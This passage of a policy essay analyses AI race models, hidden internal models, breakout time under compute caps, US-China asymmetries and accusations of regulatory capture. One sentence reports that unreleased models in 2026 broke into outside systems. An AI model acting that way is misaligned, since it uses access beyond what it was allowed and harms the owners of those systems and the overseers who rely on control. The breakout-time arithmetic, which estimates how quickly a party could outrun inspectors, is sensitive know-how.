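| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Public knowledge of capabilities is usually more dangerous here because the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Public knowledge is safer in the fourth row, where hostility is moderate and skill matters less.

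Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

In this formula, e is the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. When m is very large, the better performer almost always wins. In the main simulation, with high hostility, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. When m is 6, a state with a small performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

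Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was ahead and set off the space race. Four cases chosen to fit a two-by-two table can't establish the theory, but the missile case shows that secrecy lets a party exaggerate what it has.

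In the cap example, Birch thinks it is five points behind when it is really 15 behind. According to these models, it might cut corners to win a race that looks close. Learning about the 170 could persuade Birch to stop, or make it more desperate if it still saw a chance of catching up. The outcome depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI.

The parties can't make an agreement in either model, so neither is good evidence against inspections under one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to modeling an agreement. Two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety work advances at a fixed speed, g. If capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The companies can limit their speed without a government, because each knows that if it is caught racing, the other will race too.

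Hidden models weaken that threat. If a model stays secret for a time L, a company that secretly races builds a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival can respond. With g at one half and a four-month delay, the lead is equivalent to two months of full-speed progress. When the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay. When it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In the range between, it can survive only if the delay is shorter than a critical value. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, but racing together remains a possible outcome even then.

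Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to agreements than the two older results, though it probably understates the problem. In their model, an AI system brings profit and risk only after deployment. In 2026, however, unreleased models broke into outside systems and sped up their developers' research.

### Progress saved up under a limit

A party can also shorten its breakout time, the time from compliance to a prohibited capability, without breaking the agreement. If the last step towards that capability is a training run, it takes

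time = FLOP required / (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If researchers make training six times as efficient, reaching the same capability takes about five days. Inspectors who need two weeks to detect a run and raise the alarm would do so before the 29-day run finished, but not before the five-day run did. The table shows how quickly the time left to respond shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

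| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | 29 days | 29 days |
| 2 times | 29 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 6 times | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |

If a party has already trained the model, it doesn't need the training run. Under a cap of 165, Alder could put its 170 model back into use as soon as staff had loaded it onto enough chips.

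Lowering a compute cap as training improves would stop permitted models from getting stronger, but it would not lengthen breakout time, because a party breaking the agreement would ignore the cap. To keep the run at 29 days after a sixfold gain, the party would have to give up five sixths of its chips, keeping about 16,700. Splitting the chips into small groups would be less drastic and would still delay a breakout, because the party would first have to reconnect them.

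Limits on research address the cause more directly. Larsen and colleagues want a limit on pretraining research, and warn that unused methods could also leak or be stolen and speed up other developers. Other kinds of agreement leave companies with different reserves. Moving chips from research to serving customers leaves a company with computing power it can quickly move back, and delaying deployment leaves it with finished models.

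A limit on research is hard to enforce, because ideas take up no space and small experiments need few chips. It would still help even if people sometimes evaded it. If the limit cut the yearly gain from research from sixfold to twofold, a run would take three times as long after one year as it would without the limit, and nine times as long after two.

Larsen and colleagues don't think saved-up progress is a reason to reject limits. They argue that it makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that the parties might lift the limit gradually or never lift it. This argument is convincing if the agreement ends as planned. If the agreement collapses, nobody will manage a gradual return, and the party with the largest stock of chips, methods and finished models will advance fastest.

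### The United States and China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, measured by public releases. The article adds roughly two months, a personal estimate, for models that American companies hold back. China would therefore be negotiating without knowing about perhaps a quarter of the gap. A cap just above the best public model could look fair in Beijing but require American companies to give up their best systems. A cap high enough to allow those systems could look like permission for the United States to pull further ahead.

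The difference in chip supply makes the positions more unequal. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. The 29-day run in the earlier example would take about 15 months on a sixteenth of the chips. The same cap on models would therefore leave the two sides with very different breakout times, so China has a reason to ask for limits on chips, while the United States might prefer limits on models.

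The size of the gap between rivals also affects which bargains are possible. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the rivals are. Hidden models make it hard for the lagging country to know what it would be giving up or what to ask for in return.

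ChinaTalk argues that the United States may not need a treaty to slow down. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research. If American companies held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. This makes slowing down alone less risky than it looks. Holding models back would also make them more valuable to spies, and ChinaTalk lists theft among the ways China already keeps up.

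### Rules that suit the company proposing them

Companies that propose AI rules know how the rules would affect their own unreleased models, and officials usually don't. In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's science and technology council, answered Amodei's and Altman's calls for pacing by telling them to go ahead and slow down. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes. He argued that if the unreleased models are so frightening, the two leading companies can slow down without new rules, an exemption from competition law or evaluators to police their rivals.

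Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the charge in more detail, arguing that audit costs and a federal approval process would protect the leaders from start-ups and from Meta's open models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, has funding and personal ties to people around Anthropic. Such ties matter even if METR's work is honest, because Birch would be unlikely to trust a supposedly neutral body with its secret scores if it thought the body was close to Alder.

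In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered an earlier version of the charge by arguing that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Another reply is that governments can't write good rules alone. In a debate presented by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says that officials often don't know what to ask, while companies know about new capabilities and how well tests work. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project agrees that officials should collect that information, but wants companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

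The reply to Sacks's challenge is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Sacks's point about two leading companies weakens this reply but doesn't refute it, since each company would have to trust the other about models it can't see. Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run on its own, as Amodei notes in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The delay is some evidence of sincerity, but outsiders can't tell how much a company gives up by delaying when it already has a stronger model in reserve.

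A rule can be good even if the party proposing it has a selfish motive. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have historically sought advantage as well as stability and disarmament, often in the same negotiations, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Officials can judge many of the complaints about AI rules by reading the proposal, for example by checking whether a threshold exempts start-ups or estimating what an audit would cost. To judge a proposed capability cap, they also need to know what the company proposing it can already do. If Alder recommends a cap of 175, officials can't tell whether that is a sacrifice unless they know that its best internal score is 170. They should therefore ask for that score, in confidence, before they discuss the cap.
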